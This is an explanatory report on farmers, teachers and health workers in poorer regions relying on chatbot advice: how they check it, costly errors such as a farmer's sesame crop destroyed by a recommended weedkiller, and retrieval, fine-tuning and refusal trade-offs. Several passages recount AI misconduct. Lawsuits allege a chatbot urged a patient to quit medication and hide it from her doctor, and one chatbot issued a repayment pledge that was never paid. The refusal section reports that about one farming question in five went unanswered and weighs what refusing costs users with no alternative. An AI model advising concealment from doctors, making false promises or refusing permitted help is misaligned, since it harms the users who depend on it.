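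In rich countries, people most often check a chatbot's answers by searching the web. Björkegren and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of how well this would work in Sierra Leone, where they studied a WhatsApp chatbot for teachers. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. Over 17 months, 469 teachers and principals sent it 40,350 questions and other messages. The researchers searched a sample of these on the local version of Google, using settings that imitated a cheap phone in the capital, Freetown, and compared the top five results with the chatbot's answers.

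| | Average chatbot answer | Average web page |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 156 words | 3,311 words |
| Data needed to load it | 0.8 kilobytes | 2,499 kilobytes |
| Cost per thousand | $0.30 | $2.41 |
| Share that raters found to contain inaccurate information | 10% | 31% |

A single web page used about 3,100 times as much data as a chatbot answer. The page's cost is for mobile data, which the teacher pays for. The chatbot's 2024 cost in the table is almost entirely for computing, which the operator pays for. The teacher therefore pays almost nothing for an answer but has to pay for the data to check it online.

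The data for one page costs only about a quarter of a cent, which would probably not stop a teacher from checking something important, even in a country with an average income of about $500 a year. Running out of data or having a very slow connection may matter more. At 100 kilobits per second, which is typical of an old mobile network, the average page would take more than three minutes to load, while the chatbot's text would arrive almost instantly. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), an earlier paper about the same chatbot, gives this as a reason for choosing WhatsApp, which uses less data than a website and works better on a poor connection. Comparing three pages would triple the cost and the wait.

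Only 2.2% of the pages had a Sierra Leonean web address, while 86% had addresses that Björkegren and colleagues count as American. These figures probably understate the local content, because the American group includes addresses ending in ".com" and ".org", which anyone can register. But some of the best local material was hard to use. The education ministry's lesson plans and syllabuses made up 1.6% of results, and 92% of those were PDF files laid out for printing, some over a hundred pages long.

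To compare quality, the researchers recruited 25 teachers from around the world to rate answers to 100 of the questions. Each answer was either the chatbot's or the text of one web page, and the teachers did not know which. They rated the chatbot's answers as more relevant, more helpful and more often correct.

This does not show that the web is a worse place to check facts, because each rater judged only one page, chosen at random from the top five. Some raters also marked a page as inaccurate because it didn't answer the question. For example, a question about the word "effect" brought up a page about "affect". A person checking an answer would skip that page and try the next. The researchers found at least three hallucinations among the chatbot's 100 answers. In one, the chatbot claimed that English has no two-letter words and then listed some.

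The questions also suited the chatbot, because most were about basic facts and concepts in school subjects and the teachers asked them in English. Exact local facts, such as market prices, would probably have been harder for the chatbot and perhaps for Google.

The chatbot may also have replaced web search, which teachers could have used to check its answers. In a survey at one group of schools, 72% of teachers said they used the chatbot instead of web search partly because they found it more trustworthy, and 65% said it worked better with their internet access. Only 3% used web search every day for teaching. Five teachers said they had stopped using web search since they got the chatbot.

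Most of these teachers had not been searching much, so the chatbot probably gave them information they would otherwise have gone without. They could spot mistakes more easily than many other users because they knew their subjects and could check a textbook. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a single confident answer may mislead people who have no outside resources to check it against. They also found that some teachers struggled to write questions the chatbot could usefully answer, even though the service included a training session.

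### How often people say they check

Surveys of people with good internet access suggest that most check a chatbot's answers only some of the time. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025, all of whom used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they checked its answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. They most often checked by looking for more information online, opening the sources the chatbot provided, or reading what other people had written about the topic.

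All three methods require internet access and the ability to read. The survey also asked about talking to friends, relatives or experts, which Americans can usually do in addition to the other three, but which may be the only option for a farmer with a basic phone.

Checking appears much rarer in a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy (cited in Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*). The figures need not conflict, because the same person can check some answers and rely on others unchecked. All of them are self-reported, and people may overstate how often they check.

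*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found no sign that people who trust chatbots more check their answers less. It studied 153 people, most of them young students of computing or engineering who used chatbots daily. Two-thirds agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, on a scale where −1 would mean that people who trusted more always checked less. The plausible range was −0.15 to 0.17, so a weak link is still possible. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation was −0.12, which could also have been due to chance.

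Checking seems to be an easy habit for these students, so the result is a poor guide to people for whom each check takes effort or money. A farmer who would have to walk two hours to ask an official is likely to make the trip only if she already has doubts. Trust could therefore matter much more in her case, though neither survey tested this.

People also can't report errors they never noticed. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, and 14% weren't sure. More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations recognized them by the poor quality of the content, such as answers that contradicted each other. A well-written answer with one wrong number would not stand out this way, especially in a spoken reply.

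### Asking neighbors, shopkeepers and officials

In a village, the second source for checking an answer is often another person. Asking someone takes no mobile data or reading, and that person may know things about the area that no website records. A shopkeeper who sells maize every day, for example, knows what it costs. A neighbor can also catch speech software's mistakes. If a farmer asked about beans and got advice meant for maize, a neighbor who grows both may well notice.

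Professional help is harder to get. In Kenya, the 2014 figure was one extension officer for every 1,000 farmers. If each farmer wanted to check one chatbot answer a month, the officer would receive about 45 requests every working day, on top of existing duties. Most farmers could not get a reply before they had to plant or spray.

Health workers have similar trouble reaching their own experts. One ASHA in Rajasthan told Wadhwa and colleagues that her supervisor worked at a health center a few kilometers away, and that she rarely had a phone signal where she worked. She usually asked another ASHA instead. A newer worker met other ASHAs only once a month.

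Asking can also be humiliating. Another ASHA once typed 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100 and asked her supervisor how to correct it. He scolded her in front of 15 colleagues and told her she should leave the job if she couldn't do something so simple. After that she stopped asking about her mistakes. The friendly peer appealed to these women partly because a chatbot doesn't scold. But their reluctance to face a supervisor could also keep them from checking a chatbot's answers.

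When someone does ask another person, the value of the check depends on whether that person's information comes from somewhere else. Suppose that a farmer wants to know whether to plant now or wait. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, and her neighbor, who judges from his own fields, is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 such questions would turn out as follows:

| | Neighbor right | Neighbor wrong |
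|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 56 | 24 |
| Chatbot wrong | 14 | 6 |

The neighbor is a useful check on the chatbot even though he is less accurate. He contradicts 14 of its 20 wrong answers, which gives the user a chance to catch them. The two agree 62 times, and they are right in 56 of those cases, or about 90%.

He also contradicts 24 of the chatbot's correct answers. In the 38 cases where they disagree, the chatbot is right more often than he is, but the farmer can't tell which of them is right in a given case. She may need a third opinion, or may believe the person she knows better.

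If a chatbot gives a farmer 100 answers and 20 are wrong, checking them with a neighbor who got his information from the same chatbot will catch none of the errors, because the neighbor will agree with all 100. The farmer can guard against this by asking how the neighbor knows, since "I planted last week and it came up well" is better evidence than "they said so on the phone".

A neighbor and a chatbot can make the same error independently, for example when a village rumor also appears in the chatbot's training text. A shopkeeper may be able to read a pesticide label aloud and correct a wrong dose, but has a reason to recommend whatever is in stock.

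Even a trained adviser may not provide an independent check on a chatbot's answer. Sehgal and colleagues tested a chatbot meant only for practicing family planning conversations with 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan. Several suggested other uses, such as asking it clinical questions or playing its voice to families. A mother who checked a chatbot's answer with an ASHA could therefore get a second chatbot answer, from someone she trusts much more than a machine.

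That trust may be strong. In the 2020 interviews in Uttar Pradesh, 19 of the 21 health workers expected patients to believe them over the app if the two disagreed. An ASHA who recognised a mistake could therefore stop it before it reached the family, but if she deferred to the app, the family might believe the mistake because they trusted her. Three of the workers said they would not tell patients if the app malfunctioned or contradicted them, because they might lose the families' trust.

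## From a wrong answer to lost crops, money or health

A person who fails to notice a wrong answer may still come to no harm. She may never act on it, or the mistake may cost her very little. A simple formula combines these possibilities:

expected harm per question = chance of a wrong answer × chance that the person follows it × average loss if she does

### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose health workers ask a chatbot 100 questions, it gets 10 of them wrong, and each wrong answer costs $20 if someone acts on it. The 10% error rate is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple and doesn't come from a test of any chatbot. The chance of following a wrong answer in each voice comes from the Rajasthan experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues.

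| Voice | Wrong answers followed | Wrong actions per 100 questions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55.6% | 5.6 | $111 |
| Friendly peer | 90% | 9.0 | $180 |
| Health department | 9.1% | 0.9 | $18 |

The friendly chatbot does about ten times as much harm as the health department, although both make ten mistakes. It would have to cut its error rate from 10% to about 1% to do as little harm. Farmers or parents might follow wrong answers at very different rates than these trained health workers did.

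The formula also assumes that people are equally likely to follow cheap mistakes and expensive ones. Suppose nine of the ten wrong answers would cost $1 each and the tenth would cost $191, for the same $20 average. Someone who follows only the nine cheap ones loses $9, while the formula gives $180, and someone who follows only the tenth loses $191, while the formula gives $20. An operator would get a better estimate by applying the formula separately to pesticide questions and planting questions.

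### How a farmer in China lost his sesame

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu lost about 25 acres of sesame in Chuzhou, in China's Anhui province, after following a chatbot's plan. The Chinese news service Litchi News, whose reporter read Wu's conversations with the chatbot, seems to have reported the loss first. Qilu Evening News (齐鲁晚报) ran the report's text on August 1 under the title *我什么都问AI* ("I ask AI everything", 2026).

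Wu had started using the app more than a year earlier. He was doubtful at first, but its advice on when to spray and fertilize was good, and he came to rely on it completely. On July 10 he asked about weeds and insects in his sesame. The app wrote a full plan for spraying the crop by drone with two weedkillers, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides. The day after he sprayed, the weeds and the sesame were both dying, the sesame faster. The model could evidently produce the fact that would have saved the crop, but the app identified fomesafen as the cause only after Wu asked what had gone wrong.

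Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields, but sesame is also a broadleaf plant, as Tom's Hardware explains in *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* (2026). Agricultural technicians told Litchi News that farmers can use fomesafen with some other crops, but only by aiming it at the weeds. According to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, Wu had told the app that he wanted to use a drone. The app recommended fomesafen even though a drone would spray it on the sesame as well as the weeds.

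Wu had several chances to catch the mistake. Local pesticide shops told the reporter that fomesafen must not be used on sesame. *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (Baixing Guanzhu 百姓关注, 2026) reports that Anhui has a public telephone line, 12316, where specialists answer pesticide questions, and township advisers who can visit a field. Small print at the top of the chat warned that AI answers might be wrong and needed checking, but Wu said he had never noticed it.

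He could also have sprayed a small patch first. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) puts the loss at 150,000 yuan, a little over $20,000. The farm covered 150 *mu* (about 25 acres), so he lost about 1,000 yuan per mu. Because the damage appeared within a day, a trial on one mu would have cost him less than 1% of what he lost. However, the original report gives no figure for the loss, and Asia Business Daily attributes the estimate only to Chinese media.

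The original report also leaves out Wu's schooling, the quality of his internet connection, and whether whoever sold him the chemicals asked what crop they were for. Baixing Guanzhu identifies the app as Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists the product as unconfirmed. Customer service staff told Litchi News that the app combines public information from the web and that they would look for the source of the mistake. The model may have repeated an error from a web page, applied soybean advice to sesame, or invented the combination.

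Wu had 25 acres and the use of a drone, so he was probably better off than most of the farmers who use the services in Kenya and Bihar. His case suggests that a year of good answers can lead an experienced farmer to stop checking them, but it is not evidence that low literacy or poor connectivity contributed to the loss.

### Cases in medicine and money

The best-known medical cases involve people in rich countries, some well educated. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who wanted to avoid the chloride in table salt and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide for three months, then arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, when the normal maximum is 7.3, and he stayed for three weeks. He had studied nutrition at college, which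 may have given him the confidence to experiment on himself. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none made the same mistake, but their answers were incomplete.

Two American lawsuits from 2026 make more serious claims, which remain allegations. In July a former pastor in Florida sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting urgent treatment for a blood clot in his lung (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency*, 2026). In October the parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy sued over her death (Hindustan Times, *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT advised her to gradually stop taking her medicine and hide this from her doctor. OpenAI expressed sorrow and said it had removed the model from the app (Amar Ujala,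 *डॉक्टर को भूल जाओ, मैं सही सलाह दूंगा*, 2026, in Hindi).

In November 2026 the Pharmacy Council of India, which regulates the pharmacy profession, warned against choosing medicines based on AI suggestions, as Farhat (2026) reports in *Don't Blindly Trust AI for Medicine Prescriptions*. The warning is a regulator's opinion and doesn't establish how many patients have been harmed.

Well-documented cases about government services are harder to find. The closest parallel involves an airline ticket. A Chinese traveler asked the chatbot Doubao what it would cost to cancel a flight, and its answer was 5% of the fare. The airline kept 40%, and he lost 600 yuan, or about $85. Doubao then generated a formal pledge to repay him, according to Caitongshe (财通社), in *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026). He never received that money and went to court. Doubao's terms of use make users responsible for how they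 use its answers. A farmer who missed the deadline for a seed subsidy because of a similar wrong answer would probably find it much harder to sue.

### Why most losses leave no record

Wu's loss was unusually easy to document because his crop died within a day, the conversation was still on his phone, and he took the story to a news organization. Even so, the AI Incident Database has only three news reports about it.

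Most losses would be harder to trace. A wrong planting date might reduce the harvest months later, and the farmer might blame the rain. Someone who called a telephone line has no copy of the answer, and someone who asked through a nephew may not know that it came from a chatbot. A parent who keeps a sick child at home because a chatbot said the fever was harmless may never learn that an earlier visit to the clinic would have helped. A nurse who treats a farmer for pesticide poisoning has little reason to ask where he learned how much pesticide to use.

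If one in five people who suffered a loss connected it with the chatbot, one in ten of those reported it to someone who keeps records, and one in twenty of those records became public, each public case would represent 1,000 losses. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio could be much higher or lower, but they show how a short list of cases could be consistent with widespread harm.

The press also underreports harm from bad human advice. A farmer who kills his crop on a shopkeeper's advice rarely makes international news, so published cases can't show whether chatbots do more damage than shopkeepers.

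Even the cases that reach a database may be misreported. *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that changed 150 mu to 150 acres, six times the field's actual size. Tom's Hardware relied on a machine translation that turned fomesafen into "flusulfasulfaether", so a farmer reading the story would not have known which product to avoid.

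### What makes a mistake more or less costly

Wrong answers do more harm when people can't undo what they did. A farmer who hears a wrong market price can check with a trader before selling, but she can't remove weedkiller once she has sprayed it on her crop, or a tablet once her child has swallowed it. Telling other people can also make a decision hard to reverse. Caitongshe describes a man who asked Doubao for a lucky date to bury his mother. When he asked again, the app gave a different answer, but he had already told the relatives.

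The harm from a wrong answer depends as much on a family's savings as on the mistake. Suppose a chatbot's advice leads two families to sow too early, and each loses $50 of seed. One has savings, buys more seed the same week, and is $50 poorer. The other has to borrow, misses the rains, and loses a harvest worth $300. Distance from a clinic has a similar effect when the advice is medical. If a chatbot wrongly tells parents to wait before getting help for a sick child, a family near a clinic can still go as soon as the child gets worse, but a family four hours away may arrive too late.

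Some of the same hardships can stop a wrong answer from doing damage. A farmer wrongly told to use a weedkiller on her sesame, for example, won't kill the crop with it if she can't afford to buy it. In the survey of more than 800 farmers in Kenya and Bihar that Collis and colleagues report, half of those who had not applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the necessary supplies. A third of all the farmers found some information hard to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so.

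But poverty and confusing answers keep people from following good advice as well as bad. They also don't stop people from following bad advice that is simple and free, such as waiting at home with a feverish child. 30% of the farmers had a university, polytechnic or other higher degree, so the share who struggle to understand the answers is probably larger among smallholders in general.

People may also follow only part of an answer. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) compared what farmers said they did with what a chatbot had advised. The research company telephoned 450 randomly chosen Kenyan users of Farmer.Chat in July and August 2025. Digital Green had supplied each user's last three questions and the chatbot's answers. Interviewers saw only the questions, so they could not prompt farmers with the recommended action.

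About two-thirds of the farmers said they had acted on an answer. Of these actions, 39% matched the advice completely, 41% matched partly and 20% did not match. The service advised one farmer to raise insects in a special unit, but the farmer reported buying pesticide instead. A partial match may be harmless, as when someone gives chickens one of two recommended supplements. But a farmer who remembers a pesticide's name and forgets how much water to add could cause harm even though the answer was correct, and the formula doesn't include such cases.

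### When one answer reaches many farmers

Nearly eight in ten of these Kenyan users had passed on advice from Farmer.Chat in the previous 30 days. Those who shared advice told a median of five men and four women, and 35% told more than ten people. If a farmer follows a wrong answer and tells nine others, and a third of them follow it too, four farms suffer instead of one. Correct advice spreads the same way, so sharing increases a chatbot's benefits as well as its harm.

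Mistakes that take longer to show can spread further. Wu's neighbors could see his dead sesame a day after he sprayed, before most would have had time to copy him. A wrong planting date may not show for weeks, and by then the whole village may have planted.

A shared mistake is also harder to recover from. When one family's crop fails, the neighbors may lend them food or seed, but they can't if their own crops failed for the same reason. A popular chatbot could cause this kind of loss by giving the same wrong answer in many villages, even if the people there never talk to each other. Extension officers would be less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time, unless they had learned it from the same manual.

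### What people would do without the chatbot

A count of wrong answers means little unless we know what people would have done without the chatbot. A farmer who gets no advice still has to choose a planting day, and she may choose a worse one than a chatbot would. Experts are scarce in India and Kenya, with fewer than one extension officer for every 750 farmers, according to Collis and colleagues. Human advisers also make mistakes, as Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju (2025) discuss in *Grounding AI in practice*. Newspapers tend to report crops that died rather than the thousands that good advice improved.

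Kenyan farmers' answers support this objection. In the 60 Decibels survey, 87% said they could not easily find a good alternative to Farmer.Chat, and 83% had never had access to anything like it. More farmers trusted friends and family (45%) or social media (43%) for farming information than trusted extension workers (33%) or farm supply shops (25%). A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten could well be the best adviser a village has ever had, so scaring people away from it might do them more harm than its mistakes do.

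A rough comparison shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a neighbor 70% of the time, and that farmers treat both the way the ASHAs treated the neutral chatbot, following 81.8% of correct answers and 55.6% of wrong ones. Each correct action gains $10 and each wrong one loses $10. For 100 questions:

| | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Net gain |
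|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 73.6 | 5.6 | $681 |
| Neighbor | 57.3 | 16.7 | $406 |

The chatbot would still be the better source of advice unless its average mistake cost more than about $59, which is six times as much as the neighbor's. Most wrong answers about planting or manure probably don't cost that much more when they come from a chatbot. But a chatbot can also suggest things a neighbor never would, such as treating a whole field with a mixture of four chemicals. If Wu had done nothing, weeds would probably have taken part of his crop, but the chatbot's plan destroyed all of it.

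The comparison also depends on who else the person could have asked. Someone with no other source may be better off with even a mediocre chatbot. In Chuzhou, the alternatives included phoning specialists and asking local advisers who visit farms. Some users have better advice available and stop using it. One man in the Kenyan survey said he used to contact extension officers but now found it easier to ask Farmer.Chat, and another said he no longer went around asking people for advice. Both men may have saved time without making worse decisions, but they had given up a possible check on the chatbot's answers.

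Many farmers who said they had no alternative to Farmer.Chat also trusted relatives, shopkeepers or officials, so they may still have had other advice. For them, the chatbot is probably an additional adviser, and its value depends on whether they make better decisions with it than they would have made with only the others' help.

### Satisfaction surveys and a trial in 600 villages

In the 60 Decibels survey of Farmer.Chat users, 82% of those asked called the chatbot's recommendations "very trustworthy", 70% had applied its advice in the previous 30 days, and 78% said it had given them a much better farming season. Only eight of the 450 respondents complained of inaccurate information. One farmer said she had stopped losing chicks to ants after using a recommended powder around the chicken house, and another said his bean harvest had gone from one sack to two.

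Users can judge some of these results, such as whether their chicks are alive. But a farmer can't know what her harvest would have been without the advice, and the survey had no comparison group of farmers without the app. A year of good rain can make even an unhelpful service look useful. Some users may also have given generous answers out of politeness, since the interviewers were calling for a study of the service.

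The survey didn't measure whether the advice was correct, either. It compared farmers' actions with Farmer.Chat's answers, so someone who followed a wrong answer would count as a complete match. And 61% of users said all or most of the information was new to them, so they had little knowledge of their own to check it against. Users in that position may rate wrong advice highly, as Wu probably would have on July 9.

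These results are also weak evidence about people who can't read. Just over half of those surveyed had been to university or a polytechnic, while 12% had only primary schooling and 1% had none. Text search was useful to 80% and voice search to 19%. Some users wanted simpler language, and others complained that they couldn't ask anything when they ran out of mobile data.

A trial in Kenya should give a better answer to the question of whether Farmer.Chat improves on existing advice. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, sets out a plan for 600 villages in Nakuru County and about 3,000 observations. A computer assigned the villages at random to four groups of 150:

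| | No video | Video |
|---|---|---|
| No help with Farmer.Chat | Comparison group | Video only |
| Help installing and using Farmer.Chat | Farmer.Chat only | Both |

The video features a local farmer and aims to raise viewers' ambitions and encourage them to consider new methods. Comparing the groups should show whether the app works better for farmers who have also seen the video. The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and ability to make decisions. The researchers will also measure production, income, and food and nutrition.

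Farmers in the comparison group can still ask relatives, shopkeepers and officials, so the trial compares Farmer.Chat with the advice people already have. The trial assigns whole villages to limit the effect of neighbors sharing advice, but some advice may still reach comparison villages and make the app look less effective than it is. The trial covers two farming seasons and is due to end in March 2027.

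An improvement in average income would be strong evidence for Farmer.Chat, but a few people could still suffer serious losses. If about 1,500 participants get the app, a disaster that affects one user in 5,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of happening to at least one of them. The result also might not hold for general-purpose chatbots.

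## Restricting answers to vetted material and testing them

An operator can prevent some wrong answers by restricting a chatbot to documents that experts have checked. Most of the services in Kenya and Bihar do this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but a service that keeps strictly to its documents has to leave some users' questions unanswered.

### How a chatbot looks up an answer

*Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (Reza, Maria and Nimi, 2026) tests search methods for farm advice in Bengali. For example, a farmer in Bangladesh might ask what to do about chickpea plants with yellow, drooping leaves.

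The operator first chooses the documents. Reza and colleagues collected 284 publications, including farming handbooks, pesticide lists and guides to crop diseases, from five government and research organizations.

Software then cuts the documents into passages short enough to search. The 284 publications became 2,882 passages, each on a single topic. A language model rewrote each passage in a standard format, and a second model compared each rewrite with the original and rejected 283 on the first attempt. The first model redid those, but agricultural experts still had to correct 12 of the 200 passages they read, so mistakes can enter the collection before anyone asks a question.

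When the farmer's question arrives, a search program picks the passages that seem closest to it, often about ten. A language model then receives the question and the passages and writes an answer. The right passage here, from page 112 of a handbook, deals with chickpea wilt, a plant disease. Much of it covers treating seed and choosing resistant varieties, which can't save plants already in the ground, so a good answer would start with what to do about the infected plants.

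Choosing and checking the documents takes a lot of work. Most of the teams in Kenya and Bihar used dozens of sources, and some used more than 100, according to Collis and colleagues. Even when the material was free, qualified staff had to read it to remove wrong, outdated or irrelevant advice. The teams also repeated much of each other's work, because nobody keeps a central list of existing farming information.

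### Where the lookup fails

The search program may miss the right passage. Reza and colleagues compared a program that matches words with one that matches meaning, which it does by turning each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The table shows how often the right passage was among the top ten results:

| Search method | Farmers' everyday questions | Formally worded safety questions |
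|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 52.3% | 53.9% |
| Matching meaning | 9.3% | 97.0% |

The safety questions used the names of chemicals and crop varieties, much as official documents do, while the farmers described what they saw. The chickpea question, for example, doesn't include the word "wilt". The researchers attribute the 9.3% to this difference in vocabulary, but that doesn't explain why matching words, which depends even more on shared vocabulary, did over five times as well. The test was also strict because it counted only one passage per question as correct, even if another contained usable advice. An operator who tests a search program on formally worded questions may greatly overestimate how well it will serve farmers.

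Combining the two methods found the right passage for 53.9% of all questions, slightly more than either method alone. When the questions were in English and the documents in Bengali, matching words found the right passage for only 0.4%. A service that translates its callers' questions into English therefore has to translate its documents too, or search by meaning.

Sometimes the vetted material doesn't contain the answer. *KrishokBondhu* (2025) describes a telephone advice service for Bengali-speaking farmers. Of the service's responses, 18.2% were poor, mostly on topics or recent developments that its documents covered barely or not at all.

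Documents can also be out of date. The Bengali collection spans 1999 to 2024, and the search test counts finding a page from 1999 as a success. If a regulator has since banned a pesticide recommended on that page, a chatbot that repeats the page accurately will give dangerous advice, and comparing the answer with its source would not reveal the problem.

Finally, the model may depart from the passage. Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026), in *KrishokChat*, asked models in Bengali how to treat crop problems, first from memory and then with the correct passage in front of them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the source's chemicals, doses and units exactly:

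| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with passage | Chemical hallucinations from memory | Chemical hallucinations with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 51.7% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.7% | 54.1% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32.9% | 49.8% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.3% | 41.3% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 30.6% | 1.7% | 5.5% |

Every model gave more correct answers when it had the right page, but 4% to 7% of the answers still contained unsupported chemical advice. Most of the other failures were omissions. The two smallest models hallucinated less when answering from memory, because their answers then tended to be evasive and the page made them more definite. None of the models tested was among the strongest of late 2026, which may copy a dose more reliably.

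Simple software can catch some of these errors. The *KrishokChat* test extracts the chemicals and doses from each answer and compares them with those in the source. A live service could do the same and hold back any answer that names a product its documents don't list for that crop. This check would have stopped the plan that killed Wu's sesame in Anhui if the vetted pages on sesame did not list fomesafen.

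### How Farmer.Chat builds and maintains its content

Digital Green's Farmer.Chat is the best-documented service of this kind. In *Farmer.Chat*, Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) describe an early version that had answered more than 300,000 questions in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Its material on dairy farming in Kenya included training manuals, posters about cattle housing and a table of banned farm products. Software summarized the documents, sorted them by topic and split them where the subject changed. It also transcribed and translated farming videos so the chatbot could search them.

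When a farmer asked a question, the system rephrased it using the earlier conversation and split it into simpler questions. It then retrieved passages, had GPT-4 discard some and rank the rest, and had GPT-3.5 write the reply. This took nine seconds on average, about a third of it spent on ranking.

In an automated check of more than 1,000 questions, 71% of the retrieved material was relevant. Nearly 80% of answers kept closely to the retrieved text, while about 10% scored low, including one that confused bacterial blight with coffee late blight. The paper calls this score a measure of factual accuracy, but it is based only on comparing the answer with the retrieved text, so an answer that faithfully repeated an outdated page would get the highest score.

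To maintain the content, staff read conversation logs, collect users' ratings and look for questions that the documents can't answer. Digital Green also has experts correct the chatbot's answers afterward. By early 2026, they had reviewed more than 25,000 questions and answers, prioritizing common questions, unfamiliar topics and answers in which the model had low confidence. Two reviewers independently score a fifth of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles disagreements. Reviewers flag and exclude any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or leaves out required safety instructions.

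This regional review matters because the right advice depends on location. Rice farmers in Bihar and western Kenya face different pests and pesticide rules, so an answer vetted for one region may be wrong in the other.

### Refusing to answer, and what it costs

If the documents don't support an answer, it may be safest for the chatbot not to give one. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes that, for high-risk questions, software check whether there is enough evidence before the model writes anything. If there isn't, the chatbot should express uncertainty or recommend a local expert.

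Operators seldom publish how often their services fail to answer. In the 2024 version of Farmer.Chat, about 25% of questions went unanswered. GPT-4 sorted these by cause, and Singh and colleagues report that 66% were farming questions on which the documents had too little information, 11% were about crops the service didn't cover, and 23% had nothing to do with farming. So about one farming question in five got no answer. In a telephone survey, users asked for guaranteed responses. Farmer.Chat has since grown to more than a million users, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, and the unanswered share may be very different now.

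A refusal costs most to people who have nobody else to ask. Suppose that a model would get 80% of these unsupported questions right, that a correct answer is worth $10 to the farmer, and that she follows whatever she hears. Some farmers could instead ask an extension officer, whose advice is worth $6 on average, while others have no alternative:

| Question | Loss from a wrong answer | Average value of answering | Farmer with no alternative | Farmer who can ask an officer |
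|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to weed | $30 | 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $30 = $2 | Better to answer | Better to refuse |
| How much pesticide to mix | $100 | 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $100 = −$12 | Better to refuse | Better to refuse |

One rule for all questions will therefore serve some people badly. An operator could refuse to give pesticide and medicine doses without a source but be more lenient with questions about weeding. Adjusting for the user is harder, since the service rarely knows who has an officer nearby. Someone who is refused an answer may also ask a general-purpose chatbot, which will probably give one.

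A very strict rule would also block some of the most useful advice. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant in Punjab that combines farming documents with weather forecasts and field sensor readings. Its answers followed the evidence less closely when they had to combine several of these sources. But farmers often need answers that do this, as the bean farmer in Embu did when she asked when to plant.

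### Training a model on experts' facts

A model can also learn vetted facts through *fine-tuning* instead of looking them up. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the answers it should give. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, March 2026) reports how well this worked for farmers' questions from Bihar.

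Experts at Digital Green corrected and approved answers to 11,966 questions. Software split these answers into 110,723 separate facts, such as the amount of the first dose of urea for rice and the day to apply it. The researchers then trained models to list the relevant facts for each question. Another model turned the list into a friendly reply and added safety precautions.

They tested the models on 1,197 questions that they had kept out of training. *Recall* is the share of the expert's facts that the model also gave, and *precision* is the share of the model's facts that the expert's answer contained. The F1 score combines them:

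F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, no extra training | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, about 12,000 expert examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o, 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
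| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, about 12,000 expert examples | 15.1% | 84.3% | 25.6% |

GPT-4o Mini gave two or three of every ten facts in an expert's answer before training and about five after. Precision fell, which the researchers consider acceptable because they think leaving out a dose or precaution is riskier than adding something slightly imprecise. That is debatable, because precision counts every claim missing from the expert's answer the same way, whether it is true extra information or advice to use a weedkiller that kills the crop.

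The researchers therefore also looked for direct contradictions of the experts, such as a dose ten times too high. On 200 pesticide questions, the rate was 1.4% for the complete trained system and 3.2% for untrained models. These rates amount to only about three and six contradictions, so the difference could be due to chance. In a blind comparison on 308 questions, agronomists preferred the trained GPT-4o Mini's answer 65.9% of the time, although they could not choose a tie.

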